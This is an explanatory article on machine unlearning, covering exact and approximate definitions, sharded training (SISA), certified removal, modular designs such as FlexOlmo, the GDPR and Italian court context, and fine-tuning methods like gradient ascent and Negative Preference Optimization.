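# Machine unlearning, and whether learning-rate adjustments can take its place

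## What does it mean for a trained model to forget?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove particular information from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The information might be a patient's records, copyrighted novels, a false claim, or chemistry that would help someone make a weapon. Computer scientists worked on a version of the problem more than twenty years ago for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, and called it "decremental learning". In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) date its present prominence to around 2016, when technical experts and policymakers began to propose unlearning as a way to honour the European "right to be forgotten". Since then, the term has come to be used much more broadly for large language models, and researchers now disagree about what it covers.

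### How training leaves its mark

A neural network is, for present purposes, a long list of numbers that turn an input into an output. These numbers are its parameters, or weights, and training adjusts them. For each example the computer works out a loss, a number that says how badly the model predicted the example. It then works out a gradient, which gives, for every parameter, the direction and steepness with which the loss changes as that parameter changes. The parameters move a short way against the gradient, so that the loss falls:

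new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

Stochastic gradient descent updates a model's parameters by the rule wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇L(wₜ, xₜ), where wₜ is the parameters after t steps, xₜ is the example (in practice a small batch) used at that step, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. The learning rate, η, scales the size of each step. The optimisers engineers use in practice refine this rule but keep its basic form.

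The update rule used in training doesn't store a copy of each example or record what that example changed in the model. If a developer later deletes an example from the dataset, the model therefore stays unchanged.

A toy model with one parameter shows why undoing an example's training step may not remove its influence. Suppose the parameter starts at 0 and is the model's guess at some number. The loss is half the squared error, so the gradient is the guess minus the right answer, and the learning rate is 0.1. Example A has the answer 10 and moves the parameter from 0 to 1. Example B has the answer 2 and moves it from 1 to 1.1. Deleting A from the training data afterwards leaves the parameter at 1.1, whereas a model trained only on B would have ended at 0.2. Subtracting A's step of 1 gives 0.1, which is still wrong because A also affected B's step. A had already moved the parameter closer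 to B's answer, so B moved it by 0.1 instead of 0.2.

Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021) worked out the general version in *Unrolling SGD*. They wrote the final parameters as the starting parameters plus two sums. The first contains every example's gradient, computed at the starting parameters. These terms don't depend on the order of the examples, so a developer can add back an unwanted example's terms with little computation. The second contains corrections for how each step changed the gradients of all later steps, which depend on the second derivatives of the loss. In a run of t steps, the dominant part of this second sum has t − 1 terms that involve a given example, and each takes at least as much computation as an ordinary gradient. With one example per step, computing these terms takes as much work as the whole training run. With batches of b examples, it takes 1/b as much, which is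 still a lot for one record. Thudi and colleagues therefore undo only the example's part of the first sum and accept the remaining error. Their expansion is an approximation around the starting point, so it explains the source of the difficulty better than it predicts the exact amount of computation for a large model.

As Bogen and colleagues explain, a developer can find and delete a record in the training data, as in a database, but has no way to do the same in the model's parameters. The only sure way to remove the record's influence is to delete it from the data first and then train a new model.

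### Exact and approximate unlearning

The full training data, D, is divided into the forget set, F, which contains the examples whose influence must be removed, and the retain set, R, which contains everything else. Researchers judge unlearning against the retrained reference, a model trained from scratch on R alone. This reference shows what the original model would have been like if it had never been trained on F.

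Training involves chance, so the question has no single answer. The order of the examples varies from run to run, and even with the order and the starting point fixed, rounding in the hardware can lead to different final parameters. The definitions therefore compare probability distributions over models. Write Train(S) for the random model that comes out of training on a dataset S, Unlearn(M, F) for the model that a procedure returns when given a trained model M and a forget set, and P[·] for a distribution. Unlearning is exact if

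P[Unlearn(Train(D), F)] = P[Train(R)]

for every dataset D and every forget set F within it. In words, the procedure yields each possible model with the same probability as retraining would, so nobody could tell from the result which of the two the developer had done. Retraining meets this definition trivially and at full price. Splitting the data into shards, each with its own small model, cuts the price.

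Approximate unlearning loosens the equality:

d( P[Unlearn(Train(D), F)], P[Train(R)] ) ≤ τ

where d is some measure of distance between distributions and τ is a tolerance fixed in advance. One widely used choice comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a result can reveal about any one record. For every set S of possible models, it requires

Pr[Unlearn(Train(D), F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Train(R) ∈ S] + δ

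and the same inequality with the two sides exchanged. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome may be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, stress that many choices of d are reasonable so long as the baseline stays the retrained model. That is right as far as it goes, but a claim of approximate unlearning that names neither d nor τ commits its author to very little.

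Thudi and colleagues also distinguish definitions that compare models' parameters from those that compare their outputs. Models with equal parameters have equal outputs, but the reverse is not true, because reordering a neural network's internal units along with their weights changes the list of parameters without changing any output. Here, "equal outputs" means equal on every possible input. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) stress in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that agreement on a finite list of prompts does not establish exact unlearning.

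Meeting this definition guarantees less than people tend to expect. Suppose a developer removes all of one patient's records and retrains the model. Bogen and colleagues point out that the new model has still learned from similar patients. If a user enters the missing patient's age and address, the model may infer and state a sensitive fact about that patient's health. The definition still counts this as perfect unlearning, although the patient would be unlikely to consider the information forgotten.

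Someone also has to decide what belongs in F. To make a model forget Spiderman, should a developer remove only the copyrighted images, or also holiday photos of children in Spiderman costumes? Including everything red, blue and spider-like would surely work, but the model would also forget much that has nothing to do with Spiderman.

### Removal, suppression and a quarrel over a word

"Unlearning" now refers to two aims. Removal takes the influence of certain training data out of the model's parameters. Suppression stops the model, or the product built around it, from stating certain things, regardless of what the parameters still hold.

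The drift from one to the other has a plain cause. An image classifier that has forgotten a photograph still answers "cat" or "dog". A language model can write almost anything, so people began to ask for control over what it writes. A developer can suppress an answer by further training that makes it less likely, or by a filter that screens the output and leaves the parameters alone. (A filter against Spiderman has to recognise Spiderman, so the product as a whole keeps the knowledge even if the model inside has lost it.)

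Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for deleting the influence of a precisely specified dataset, with the retrained model as the standard. They propose other names for the other goals, such as suppression, editing, obfuscation or alignment, mainly because those goals depend on somebody's policy. If a model must forget Stephen King, does that cover his biography, his plots, quotations from his books, or the film versions? If it must forget that Paris is the capital of France, may it still say that the Eiffel Tower stands in the French capital? The training data cannot determine the answers, so a product team has to decide, and two teams may decide differently. A forget set avoids this ambiguity because each example is either in it or not.

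Their best argument is a hypothetical case. A developer trains its model, without permission, on worked mathematical solutions, or reasoning traces, that another company's model generated. Later the other company demands that the developer "unlearn" the traces. The developer trains the model to refuse the questions in that dataset, tests it on those same questions, and reports success when it fails them all. But the developer took the traces to improve the model's general mathematical skill, not to have it recite them, and the model still applies that skill to problems it has never seen.

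Under the narrow definition, by contrast, a skill must be removed, no matter how useful it has become, unless a model retrained without the traces would also have it. Yoon and colleagues admit that this is often uncomfortable, but they keep the definition. They say that a method designed to keep a skill that came from the forget set may be good engineering but does not solve the problem of unlearning.

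The argument for the wider usage is that the narrow one cannot handle some requests. Xu and colleagues observe that an unlearning request for a language model need not identify any training subset, because facts and capabilities may derive from records nobody can list. Dangerous knowledge is the clearest example, since a model might infer how to make a toxin from many ordinary chemistry papers that are each unobjectionable. There is then no sensible F, and so no model retrained without F to compare with. Even where a developer can name some documents, a model retrained without them might still infer the answer, so matching that model would not ensure safety.

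Yoon and colleagues discuss several more objections of this kind and give them a fair hearing:

- In many products the harm lies in exposure, so a model that reliably keeps quiet has done what its users need. They agree, and would call that non-disclosure.
- Retraining a frontier model is often out of reach. They reply that a goal can be hard to attain and still be the goal, and that researchers who use a stand-in for the retrained model should say so.
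- A retrained model may invent an answer where it used to know one, or give the right answer because the same fact appears elsewhere in the retain set. They accept both. The definition concerns the influence of F, and makes no promise about truth or silence.
- The field could keep "unlearning" as an umbrella term and add qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning". They could live with this, provided the qualifier also fixes what counts as evidence.

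The last proposal seems most likely to prevail, since thousands of researchers won't rename their work. But the narrow camp is right that a person who wants their data out of a model and an official who wants a model to be useless to a bomb-maker are asking for different things, and that a test that satisfies one can mislead the other.

The confusion extends to how researchers classify individual methods, even when they use the same criterion. Gradient ascent, one of the most common methods, reverses the usual training update on the forget set so that the loss rises. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, classify methods by their designers' intent and count gradient ascent as removal. Yoon and colleagues also classify by intent but count it as suppression, because it makes chosen outputs less likely and does not in general guarantee a match with a retrained model. Ren and colleagues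 also report a growing body of findings that methods meant to remove knowledge may in practice only suppress it, so the intent behind a method is a poor guide to what has happened inside the model.

### Who wants removal, and what the law has settled

The oldest motive is privacy. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, gives people a right to have a company erase their personal data when, for instance, the company no longer needs the data, processed them unlawfully, or relied on consent that the person has withdrawn. The right has exceptions, including some kinds of research. Machine-learning researchers often read Article 17 as covering trained models as well as datasets. Bogen and colleagues caution that this reading was far from settled when they wrote. They also think it would be extreme to destroy a model trained on the data of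 thousands of people or more because one of them asked.

Copyright is another reason to make a model forget. Several newspapers, including *The New York Times*, have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles in training. In copyright cases, suppression can matter more than removal, because American courts consider whether an output is substantially similar to a protected work, and a model can produce something similar without having been trained on the original.

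Developers may also want to correct facts that were false or have gone out of date, or to undo the effects of poisoned data, which an attacker plants to change how the model behaves. Poisoned data are a clear-cut case for removal because the attacker cares about the model's behaviour, not whether it can repeat the planted text. With dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry or computer security, developers aim to remove an ability, wherever it came from.

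Changing the parameters may not be enough. Xu and colleagues note that an AI product can also keep the same information in search indexes, caches, or an agent's long-term memory. A developer could unlearn a customer's medical history from the model but leave it in a memory file that the model reads at the start of every conversation.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT on 2 November 2024, and writers on unlearning often cite the case as proof that the legal pressure is real. The Tribunale di Roma (2026), the city's ordinary court, annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026, solely on jurisdictional grounds. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a single base in the EU answers to that country's authority for cross-border data processing. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such a base on 15 February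 2024, after the Garante had opened its case but before it imposed the fine. The court held that the Irish authority had jurisdiction over the case from that date.

The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a summary by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, presumes that the Irish authority will now take up the allegations. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an article by legal scholars on the European Law Blog, doubts that it can. The article argues that OpenAI's conduct around the launch ended before the company had its Irish base, so the ruling may have left that conduct beyond the reach of any authority. It also says that this was the only GDPR fine imposed over the launch of a generative AI product.

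The Garante's case against OpenAI was always weaker evidence about unlearning than its fame suggests. Garante Privacy's *provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) records that the inquiry began with press reports of a technical fault in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023. The Tribunale di Roma lists the violations that the Garante alleged: failure to report a data breach, no established legal basis for training on personal data, a deficient privacy notice, no age checks, and failure to carry out a public information campaign as ordered. The list does not include Article 17. The Garante punished OpenAI for how it had gathered and handled data, so developers would have learned little from the decision about erasing anything from a model, even if it had been upheld.

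The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, said in December 2024 that a developer cannot assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous, and the French authority has taken the same view. The Board added that an authority may order a developer to erase unlawfully processed data and, in some circumstances, the model itself. These positions make it harder to argue that the law covers only the dataset, but they set no standard for how closely a model would have to match one retrained without the data.

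### Removing and limiting

A developer can also limit what a model learns in the first place, rather than remove it afterward. They can leave out a data source, confine its effect to certain parameters, or scale the updates from it according to how much they trust it.

Removal starts from a known forget set, but by then those examples have already influenced later training steps. Limiting comes before anyone has complained, so the developer has to guess which sources will cause trouble, and every wrong guess keeps the model from learning something useful.

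We can judge both unlearning and learning-rate adjustment by comparing their results with the retrained reference. If the learning-rate factor on a source is zero, training produces the reference itself. Any factor above zero lets the source have some influence. In the one-parameter example, a factor of one tenth on A's step leaves the parameter at 0.29, compared with 0.2 for a model that never saw A and 1.1 for one that learned from A in full.

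## Can a model forget with a guarantee?

A developer can ensure that a model retains nothing from the forget set by deleting that data and retraining from scratch. The new model is never trained on the deleted examples, so the procedure itself guarantees the result and nobody has to inspect the parameters.

Developers don't retrain for every deletion request because it takes too much computing. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, trained a language model with seven billion parameters on one trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), using 512 high-end processors for three days. That is nearly 37,000 processor-hours for what is now a small model, and retraining it to honour one request would take about as long again. The developer can collect requests and retrain once, but the old model then stays in use while people wait.

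A developer can guarantee forgetting with less computation than retraining from scratch by arranging training so that each example affects only a small part of the model. Another method is to estimate an example's influence after training, subtract it, and add noise to mask the remaining error.

### Splitting the data into shards

The best-known arrangement comes from Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*. They call it SISA, for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated" training, and it works like this:

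1. Shuffle the data and split it into equal shards that have no example in common.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, and pass nothing between the models.
3. Within a shard, add the data one slice at a time, and save a checkpoint (a copy of the parameters) before each new slice.
4. To classify a new input, run every model and take a majority vote.
5. When a deletion request arrives, look up the example's shard and slice, go back to the checkpoint from just before that slice, and retrain that one model without the example.

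The other models never used the example, so they can stay as they are. This is exact unlearning, though the retrained reference is an ensemble of small models trained in the same way rather than the single large model the developer might otherwise have built.

With 10 equal shards, and leaving slices aside, one deletion costs about a tenth of a full training run. Ten deletions in one batch are much less of a bargain. A given shard escapes all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the developer should expect to retrain 10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) shards, or about 6.5. With thirty deletions the figure is 9.6 shards out of 10. For N examples, S shards and a batch of K requests, the expected number of examples to train on again is

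N × (1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ) − K

Bourtoule and colleagues find that the gain from sharding is gone by about three requests per shard. (A developer who handles ten requests one at a time does about one full run's worth of work in total. That still compares well with ten full runs.)

Slicing alone speeds up a single deletion by a factor of 1.5 at most, because on average the developer must repeat at least two thirds of the shard's training. If the example sits in the last slice, the developer repeats only the last stage of training, but later stages take longer because each one includes all the earlier slices.

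How much sharding reduces accuracy depends on how much data each model needs. Bourtoule and colleagues used 20 shards of 50 slices each and deleted 0.003% of each dataset. On a set of shopping records, SISA handled 8 deletions 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and on photographs of house numbers it handled 18 deletions 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories, each model was trained on only about 64 photographs per category. The share of test photographs whose correct label was among the system's top five guesses fell by 19 percentage points, and SISA was only 1.36 times as fast as full retraining.

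Starting each shard's model from one already trained to recognise images narrows the accuracy gap. With ten shards, Bourtoule and colleagues then lost about four percentage points of top-1 accuracy and less than one point of top-5 accuracy. But the guarantee covers only the data in the shards. If the photograph someone wants removed was used to train the original model, retraining a shard does not remove the photograph's influence.

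A developer who knows which users are likely to leave can group their data in small shards, so that most deletion requests affect a model that takes little compute to retrain. Bourtoule and colleagues worry that this could make predictions less fair, since people whom a system treats badly may be the most likely to leave. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) describes a limit of SISA's exact guarantee, which assumes that deletion requests don't depend on the models the developer has published. If people look at the model before they decide whether to withdraw, the pattern of withdrawals can carry information about the deleted data. The paper restores a guarantee for this case by drawing the shards independently.

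With language models, researchers have mostly applied sharding to fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a particular use. In *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024) freeze the original model and train adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters added to its layers. The top layer's adapter learns from slice 1, the next one down from slices 1 and 2, and so on. To delete something in slice 3, the developer switches off the adapters that learned from that slice and keeps using the model without retraining.

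A deletion in slice 1 would disable all of them. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues therefore train several copies with the slices in different orders and, after a deletion, use the copy that has lost the least. Their 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 scored 51.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, against 51.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. In an experiment with an image classifier, a thousand deletions took 2.8 times as long with SISA as with their method, and 25 times as long with full retraining.

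### Subtracting an example and hiding the remainder

In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019), Guo, Goldstein and colleagues keep a single model and compute the correction needed to remove an example. Suppose a one-parameter model is trained on the answers 2, 3 and 10, and the loss is half the squared error. The best guess is the mean, 5. To remove the 10, we start with the gradient of its loss at that guess, which is 5 − 10 = −5. Dividing this by the curvature of the remaining loss, which is 2 (one for each remaining example), gives −2.5. Adding that to the guess gives 2.5, which is the mean of 2 and 3 and exactly what retraining without the 10 would produce.

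With many parameters the same correction reads

w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ

where w* is the trained parameters, Δ is the gradient of the removed example's share of the loss, and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the remaining data. Mathematicians call this a Newton step. It treats the loss around w* as a smooth bowl, a quadratic function, and jumps to the bottom.

For squared error, the loss is such a bowl, so the step is exact. For logistic regression, a standard yes-or-no classifier, the curvature changes as the parameters move, so the step slightly misses the minimum and leaves a small gradient. Guo and colleagues prove that if the inputs have length at most 1, the size of this gradient is at most 1/(λ²(n − 1)), where n is the number of training examples and λ is the strength of a penalty that keeps the parameters small. More data and a stronger penalty both lower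 this bound.

Even a small trace of a deleted example in a model's parameters can reveal that the model was trained on it. Guo and colleagues imagine a linear model in which each training example has its own parameter, which starts at zero and changes only if the example is in the data. If a correction reduces that parameter to 0.001, the nonzero value still proves that the example was there. Training on a source with a tiny learning rate would leave the same kind of trace in such a model.

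To hide the remainder, the developer adds a random linear term to the loss during the original training, which shifts the final parameters by an unpredictable amount. If the shift is large enough compared with the remainder, an observer can't tell one from the other. This achieves approximate unlearning in its (ε, δ) form, in which, roughly, ε limits how much an observer can learn and δ limits the chance that they learn more.

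Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the developer retrained the model or corrected it. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, examining the parameters can move that estimate from 50% to at most 52.5%. Guo and colleagues also show that if the noise is normally distributed, with a scale of c times the largest possible remainder divided by ε, then δ = 1.5 × e^(−c²/2). Setting c to 5 makes δ about six in a million. Halving ε requires doubling the noise, which makes the model less accurate.

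The remainders also add up. After T deletions, their worst-case total is T times what it is after one. If the noise is only large enough to hide a hundred deletions, the guarantee doesn't cover the hundred-and-first, and the developer has to retrain the model.

Differential privacy, from which Guo and colleagues took the form of their guarantee, compares two ordinary training runs and involves no removal step. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

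Pr[Train(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Train(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every set S of possible models and every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one example. Engineers usually achieve this by capping each example's gradient and adding noise throughout training.

Guo and colleagues observe that a model trained with differential privacy already satisfies their definition for a single deletion, even if the removal procedure does nothing. Bourtoule and colleagues reject differential privacy as a substitute for unlearning, because each example still has some influence unless ε is zero, and a model can't learn from its data when ε is zero. Xu and colleagues likewise say that differential privacy bounds the influence of training data but does not carry out a later request to remove some of it.

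Both sides have the mathematics right but disagree about whether a tolerance is good enough. A company could truthfully tell a customer that it did nothing about her request because her record had hardly affected the model, and she might reasonably want more. A practical objection is that most differentially private models lose a lot of accuracy even with a large ε. Guo and colleagues see certified removal as a compromise between losing that accuracy and retraining the model.

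### Why the proofs stop short of large networks

The Newton step needs a convex loss, meaning one whose graph never rises above a straight line between two of its points. With the penalty on large parameters, such a loss has a single lowest point. Retraining therefore leads to that point, and a proof can bound how far the corrected model is from it. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) notes that all the earlier theoretical work on certified unlearning it cites, including that of Guo and colleagues, assumes convexity.

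The loss of a neural network has many valleys. Retraining without the deleted example may end in a different valley, while a Newton step moves only toward the bottom of the valley the model is already in. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* suggests that similar proofs should work if the lowest point stays in the same valley after the deletion and the loss is strongly convex there. These conditions are plausible for a few deletions, but someone would still have to show that they hold for the network in question.

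The size of the Hessian is also a problem. It has one entry for every pair of parameters, so for a model with seven billion parameters it would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. According to Bourtoule and colleagues, Guo and colleagues avoid this problem for non-linear models by either pretraining on public data, which the guarantee doesn't cover, or using features from a differentially private network.

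Some later proofs don't assume convexity, but they require a known limit on how fast the gradient can change, because that limit determines how much noise to add. According to *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025), this effectively excludes modern networks, for which the limit is hard to compute. The paper's method, which uses clipping and noise, doesn't require it. Ren and colleagues list other recent attempts, such as approximating the inverse of the Hessian or updating only the parameters that matter most.

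So certificates for deep networks may now be possible, but they remain unlikely for large language models. In *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* (2025), Kuo, Setlur and colleagues could not see how to extend the existing guarantees even to fine-tuning all of a language model's parameters.

### A module for each owner

Separating the data avoids these difficulties because the proof no longer depends on the shape of the loss. *Separable Expert Architecture* (2026), which describes a design for personalised language models, states that if a user's information never enters the shared parameters, unlearning only requires deletion.

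FlexOlmo applies the idea to organisations that won't hand over their data. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which some layers come in several versions, called experts, and a router chooses which to use for each token. Shi and colleagues first train a public model on public data and freeze it. Each data owner then copies the public expert and trains only that copy, plus one row of numbers in the router, on its own data. The frozen public expert runs alongside, so that every new expert is trained to work with the same public one. The owner sends back the expert and the router row but keeps the data.

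Shi and colleagues combined the public expert with seven others, trained on news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. The datasets stood in for closed ones, and their owners were imaginary. The combined model has 37 billion parameters and uses 20 billion of them at a time. It averaged 52.4 across 31 tasks, against 42.4 for the public model alone and 47.6 for the best competing method for combining separately trained models.

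A smaller test with four datasets gives an idea of how the separation affects performance. FlexOlmo scored 47.8, while a model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation and 51.5 with twice as much.

An owner opts out by having its expert and router row deleted. The other experts can stay because none of them trained on that owner's data. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and changed little on unrelated tasks. But an opt-out removes an owner's whole collection, so withdrawing a single article would mean retraining the expert without it. Nobody can opt out of the public data, which shaped the frozen parts that every expert relies on. If a newspaper's article also appears in the public web text, it remains part of the model's training data after the newspaper opts out.

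An opt-out doesn't remove all of an owner's influence if the developer uses an optional last step that Shi and colleagues describe. This step tunes all the router rows together on public documents resembling each owner's data, which are chosen with a classifier trained on the private data. An owner who later leaves has therefore slightly influenced everybody else's router row, and deleting that owner's expert doesn't undo this. Without the step, the model scores 51.3 instead of 52.4. A developer who wants the strict guarantee can accept the lower score or repeat the tuning after each departure.

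While an expert is in use, it can reveal its training data even if the data never left its owner. Shi and colleagues prompted the models with the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents and could extract 0.7% of the documents from FlexOlmo, compared with 0.1% from a public model that had never seen them. *MetaMoE* (2026) adds that each owner's router row is initially the average of numerical summaries of that owner's private documents, which reveals something about them. Memory use is also a constraint because every new owner adds a full-size expert. *FlexMoRE* (2026) replaces some of these experts with much smaller ones.

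A company with thousands of customers needs a method that takes even less computation. Kuo and colleagues fine-tune a separate copy of the same model for each client, record how much the parameters changed, and add all these changes to the original model. To remove a client, they subtract that client's changes. If 500 clients leave one after another, this method takes 499 short training runs, whereas fine-tuning again on everyone who remains takes about 125,000.

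Simply adding the clients' parameter changes together works badly with many clients, because the changes interfere. With 200 clients, the combined model did no better than one without fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues fix a random pattern of plus and minus signs before training and let each client's parameters move only in the directions of those signs. They also store a mask that records which parameters each client changed. With these masks, the model assigned a probability of 99% to the right answers. Each mask depends only on its own client's data, so the other masks remain valid when one client is removed.

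To save storage, the company doesn't keep each client's difference, so it has to recompute the difference before subtracting it. The new run must reproduce the old parameters exactly, on identical hardware and software, and the company must still have the data it is about to erase.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, test unlearning on single documents. They trained a model with one billion parameters on about six million Wikipedia articles. Each layer they modified has 500 neurons that are active for every article and a pool of 8,000 more. A random-number generator, seeded with the article's title, picks 100 from the pool. Facts found in only one article tend to be stored in its 100 neurons, where few other articles disturb them, while widely shared facts tend to be stored in the 500 common ones. To remove an article, the developer stops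 activating its 100 neurons. When they did this, the model lost the facts that a model retrained without the article also lacked, and kept those that the retrained model could infer or had learned elsewhere.

This is a good match but not a guarantee, because every article also updates the common neurons. The evidence is a measurement on one fairly small model rather than a proof. Switching neurons off also leaves their parameters in the file, and someone who knows the title and the generator could switch them on again. The developer could permanently set the parameters to zero, but each neuron in the pool is used for about 75,000 articles, and Ghosal and colleagues tested only switching neurons off.

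### What has to be in place beforehand

Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that methods that separate data during training cannot help with a model that already exists. SISA requires the developer to keep the checkpoints and an index of every example's shard and slice. Guo and colleagues' method requires noise in the original training run. The developer also has to guess what people will ask to have removed. If a model is divided by article, no single module holds all the data about a person named in three hundred articles. Ghosal and colleagues call requests that don't match a predefined source an open problem.

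An unlearning request has to specify which data to remove. Suppose forty websites carried a false rumour and the developer finds thirty of them. The developer can remove those thirty pages exactly, with a valid proof, and the model may still repeat the rumour. Xu and colleagues warn that a convenient forget set can leave out records that contributed to the model's knowledge.

The person who requested deletion can't check the result by looking at the model's parameters, because the same data can produce different models and different data can produce the same one. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore offer the training procedure as evidence, and they assume the company is honest. An auditor would have to examine the company's records of which data went into each training run.

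Even a perfect procedure guarantees forgetting only in the new model. *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) shows that someone who kept the old model can compare it with the new one and recover more of the deleted text than they could from the old model alone.

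## How do the main methods for language models work?

Developers trained most of today's language models without shards, experts or neurons reserved for single documents. To remove something from such a model they have to change it afterwards, usually with a short further training run that lowers a combined loss:

J(w) = λ_F · L_F(w) + λ_R · L_R(w)

Here w is the model's parameters, L_F is a forgetting loss on the forget set, L_R is a loss on the retain set, and λ_F and λ_R weight the two losses. Xu and colleagues add an optional third term that penalises moving the parameters far from their original values.

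The retain set is usually only a sample here, because developers don't reprocess trillions of tokens to remove a few pages. Xu and colleagues note that developers who don't have the original data must find a substitute or leave out the retain term.

Here p is the probability that the current model gives to an answer y after a question x, and p₀ is the probability that the original model gave it. The simplest retain loss is the ordinary training loss, −ln p. The other common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Minimizing it keeps the new model's predictions on the retain text close to the original model's, so the developer needs a copy of the original model during the run. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares the two, finds that the KL term preserved more, and recommends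 it as the default.

The methods differ mainly in their choice of L_F.

### Gradient ascent and its collapse

The oldest choice is to run training backwards. Gradient ascent uses

L_F = ln p

so lowering L_F raises the ordinary loss on the forget set.

In the one-parameter example, the model's guess was 1.1 after learning from A (answer 10) and B (answer 2), and a model retrained only on B would have guessed 0.2. One gradient ascent step on A moves the guess from 1.1 to 0.21, almost matching the retrained model. A second step moves it to −0.77, and after ten steps it is about −13. Gradient ascent keeps moving past the retrained model's guess because the loss it increases has no upper limit.

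A language model behaves similarly. It gives each possible next token a score and turns the scores into probabilities. The gradient of ln p with respect to the right token's own score is 1 − p. In ordinary training, this gradient shrinks towards zero as the model learns the token, so training slows down. In gradient ascent, p falls, so the gradient grows from 0.01 at p = 0.99 to 0.99 at p = 0.01, and stays near 1 however unlikely the token becomes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, prove for a simple classifier that under gradient ascent the parameters' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps.

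They call the result catastrophic collapse. They tested on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. When they made a model forget two of the authors, gradient ascent came closest to the retrained reference at the sixth step and then got rapidly worse. Stopping early would help, but they found no pattern in when to stop. When Wang and colleagues made a model forget ten authors, its score for general usefulness fell from 0.63 to zero, even with a KL retain term.

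Removing dangerous knowledge involves the same trade-off. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports that gradient ascent brought two models' scores close to random guessing on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, but also greatly reduced their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the damage by comparing two gradients at each step, the gradient of the forgetting loss on the forget set and the gradient of the ordinary loss on all other data. If their dot product is negative, the step makes the model worse on the other data. For gradient ascent, this harm was about as large as the effect on the forget set, or larger. It was worst in the layers near the input, where the researchers think the model keeps its more general knowledge.

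They also proposed a simple repair, weighted gradient ascent, which multiplies each token's term by p^α. The weight falls with p, so tokens the model has already forgotten contribute little to its updates. On the same task with ten authors, usefulness stayed at 0.64.

Low probability is also a doubtful goal. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers to a question about which of an invented author's books most clearly reflects his father's work as a radiologist. A model retrained without that author made up a plausible title, *The X-Ray of Shadows*, while a collapsed model repeated the word "keen". The original model assigned a log-likelihood of −0.007 to its own correct answer, −1.00 to the invented title and −1.50 to the string of "keen". A method that selects the least likely text will therefore favor the gibberish over the retrained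 reference model's answer.

Lu and colleagues also found that the retrained model gave the true answers a wide range of probabilities, because the retain set makes some of them easy to guess, so no single level of loss is right for every example. Their method trains a classifier to predict whose data an answer came from, and rewards the model for answers that the classifier doesn't trace to the departing owner. In the example above, the invented title scored 0.006 on this measure and the gibberish scored 0.28, which is the correct order.

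### Gradient difference

Gradient difference adds the ordinary retain loss to gradient ascent:

J = λ_F · (mean of ln p over the forget set) − λ_R · (mean of ln p over the retain set)

Each update then takes the ordinary gradient step that lowers the loss on the retain set and subtracts the one that lowers the loss on the forget set.

Adding a retain loss delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. The retain gradient is small while the model still predicts the retain text well, and it grows only once the damage has begun. The forgetting gradient has no such limit, so a weight on the retain loss that balances the two at the start can be far too small later.

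Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, measured usefulness on a scale where the original model scored about 76. The score was 67 after gradient difference had removed two invented authors, and 29 after it had removed ten. Their score for forgetting also fell, from 69 to 4, because it also counts how varied the model's output is, and a collapsed model repeats itself.

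### Negative Preference Optimization

Negative Preference Optimization, or NPO, puts a brake into the forgetting loss. Zhang and colleagues derived it from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a way of training chatbots on pairs of answers of which people preferred one. For each answer, let r be its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the original. The DPO loss is

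L_DPO = −(1/b) · ln σ(b ln r₊ − b ln r₋)

where r₊ belongs to the preferred answer, r₋ to the rejected one, b is a positive constant, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). An example in the forget set supplies a rejected answer but no preferred one. Zhang and colleagues dropped the term for the preferred answer and doubled the constant in front:

L_NPO = −(2/b) · ln σ(−b ln r) = (2/b) · ln(1 + r^b), with r = p/p₀

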